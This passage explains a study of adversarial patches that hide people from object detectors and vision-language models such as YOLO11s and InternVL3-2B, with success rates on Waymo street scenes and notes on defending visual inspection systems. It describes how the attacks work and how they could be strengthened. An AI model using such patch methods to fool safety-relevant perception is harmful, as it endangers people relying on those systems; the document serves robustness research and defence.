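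A patch can also hide a person simply by covering part of the body. The team therefore counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size. It distinguished three kinds of failure: the model returned no box, put the box around the patch, or put it somewhere else.

Success rates ranged from 18% to 78% for the object detectors and from 9% to 58% for the vision-language models, so neither type was consistently more robust. The team then tried the same patches on street scenes from Waymo's self-driving cars. These scenes differed from the pictures used to design the patches. The table shows five of the models.

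| Model | Type | Attack success, original collections | No box returned | Attack success, Waymo | No box returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Object detector | 78.3% | 72.8% | 86.1% | 81.5% |
| GDINO-Tiny | Object detector | 63.6% | 49.4% | 62.1% | 8.8% |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language | 57.7% | 56.7% | 35.4% | 4.6% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language | 55.2% | 53.4% | 15.4% | 8.9% |
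| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 20.1% | 0.0% | 39.7% | 0.0% |

On the Waymo images, GDINO-Tiny and InternVL3-2B mostly returned a box in the wrong place rather than no box. Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous, because the rest of the system can detect a missing box but may not be able to distinguish a wrong box from a correct one.

The lower success rate against InternVL3-2B on Waymo images doesn't mean that the model was safer there, because the rate leaves out pictures the model already got wrong. Such a rate can fall even when the model gets worse overall. InternVL3-2B found the person behind the grey patch in only 305 of the 999 pictures. With the adversarial patch, it found the person in about 200 of those 305, or a fifth of the whole set.

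The low scores for some vision-language models may partly reflect a weak attack. The attack was meant to stop the model from starting a box, which works well if the model begins every box with a special symbol. Qwen3-VL-2B writes coordinates as ordinary text, so an attack designed to shift the coordinates might do more damage. The wording of the instruction also affected the results. With the same patch, MiniCPM-V 4.6, the most robust model overall, failed on 9.2% of pictures with the wording used to design the patch, but on 42.7% with another wording.

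### What carries over to classifiers

The success rates in these tests don't apply directly to classifiers, because an object detector can fail by missing an object or misplacing its box. An ordinary classifier labels every image, so its errors, like misplaced boxes, look like normal answers.

Memory can help a system that sees the same object more than once, as a car does with a sign, but not a classifier that receives a single uploaded photograph.

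Many inspection systems use an object detector to draw a box around the part, then crop the image to that box and classify the crop. An attacker can exploit the first step by making the detector place the box away from the crack. On the conveyor, the holder sets the bracket's position, so the software can use a fixed crop instead of a detector. If the position varies slightly, the software can reject any box outside the range the holder allows. Both measures prevent a patch from moving the crop away from the crack, but a patch on the bracket can still change the label.
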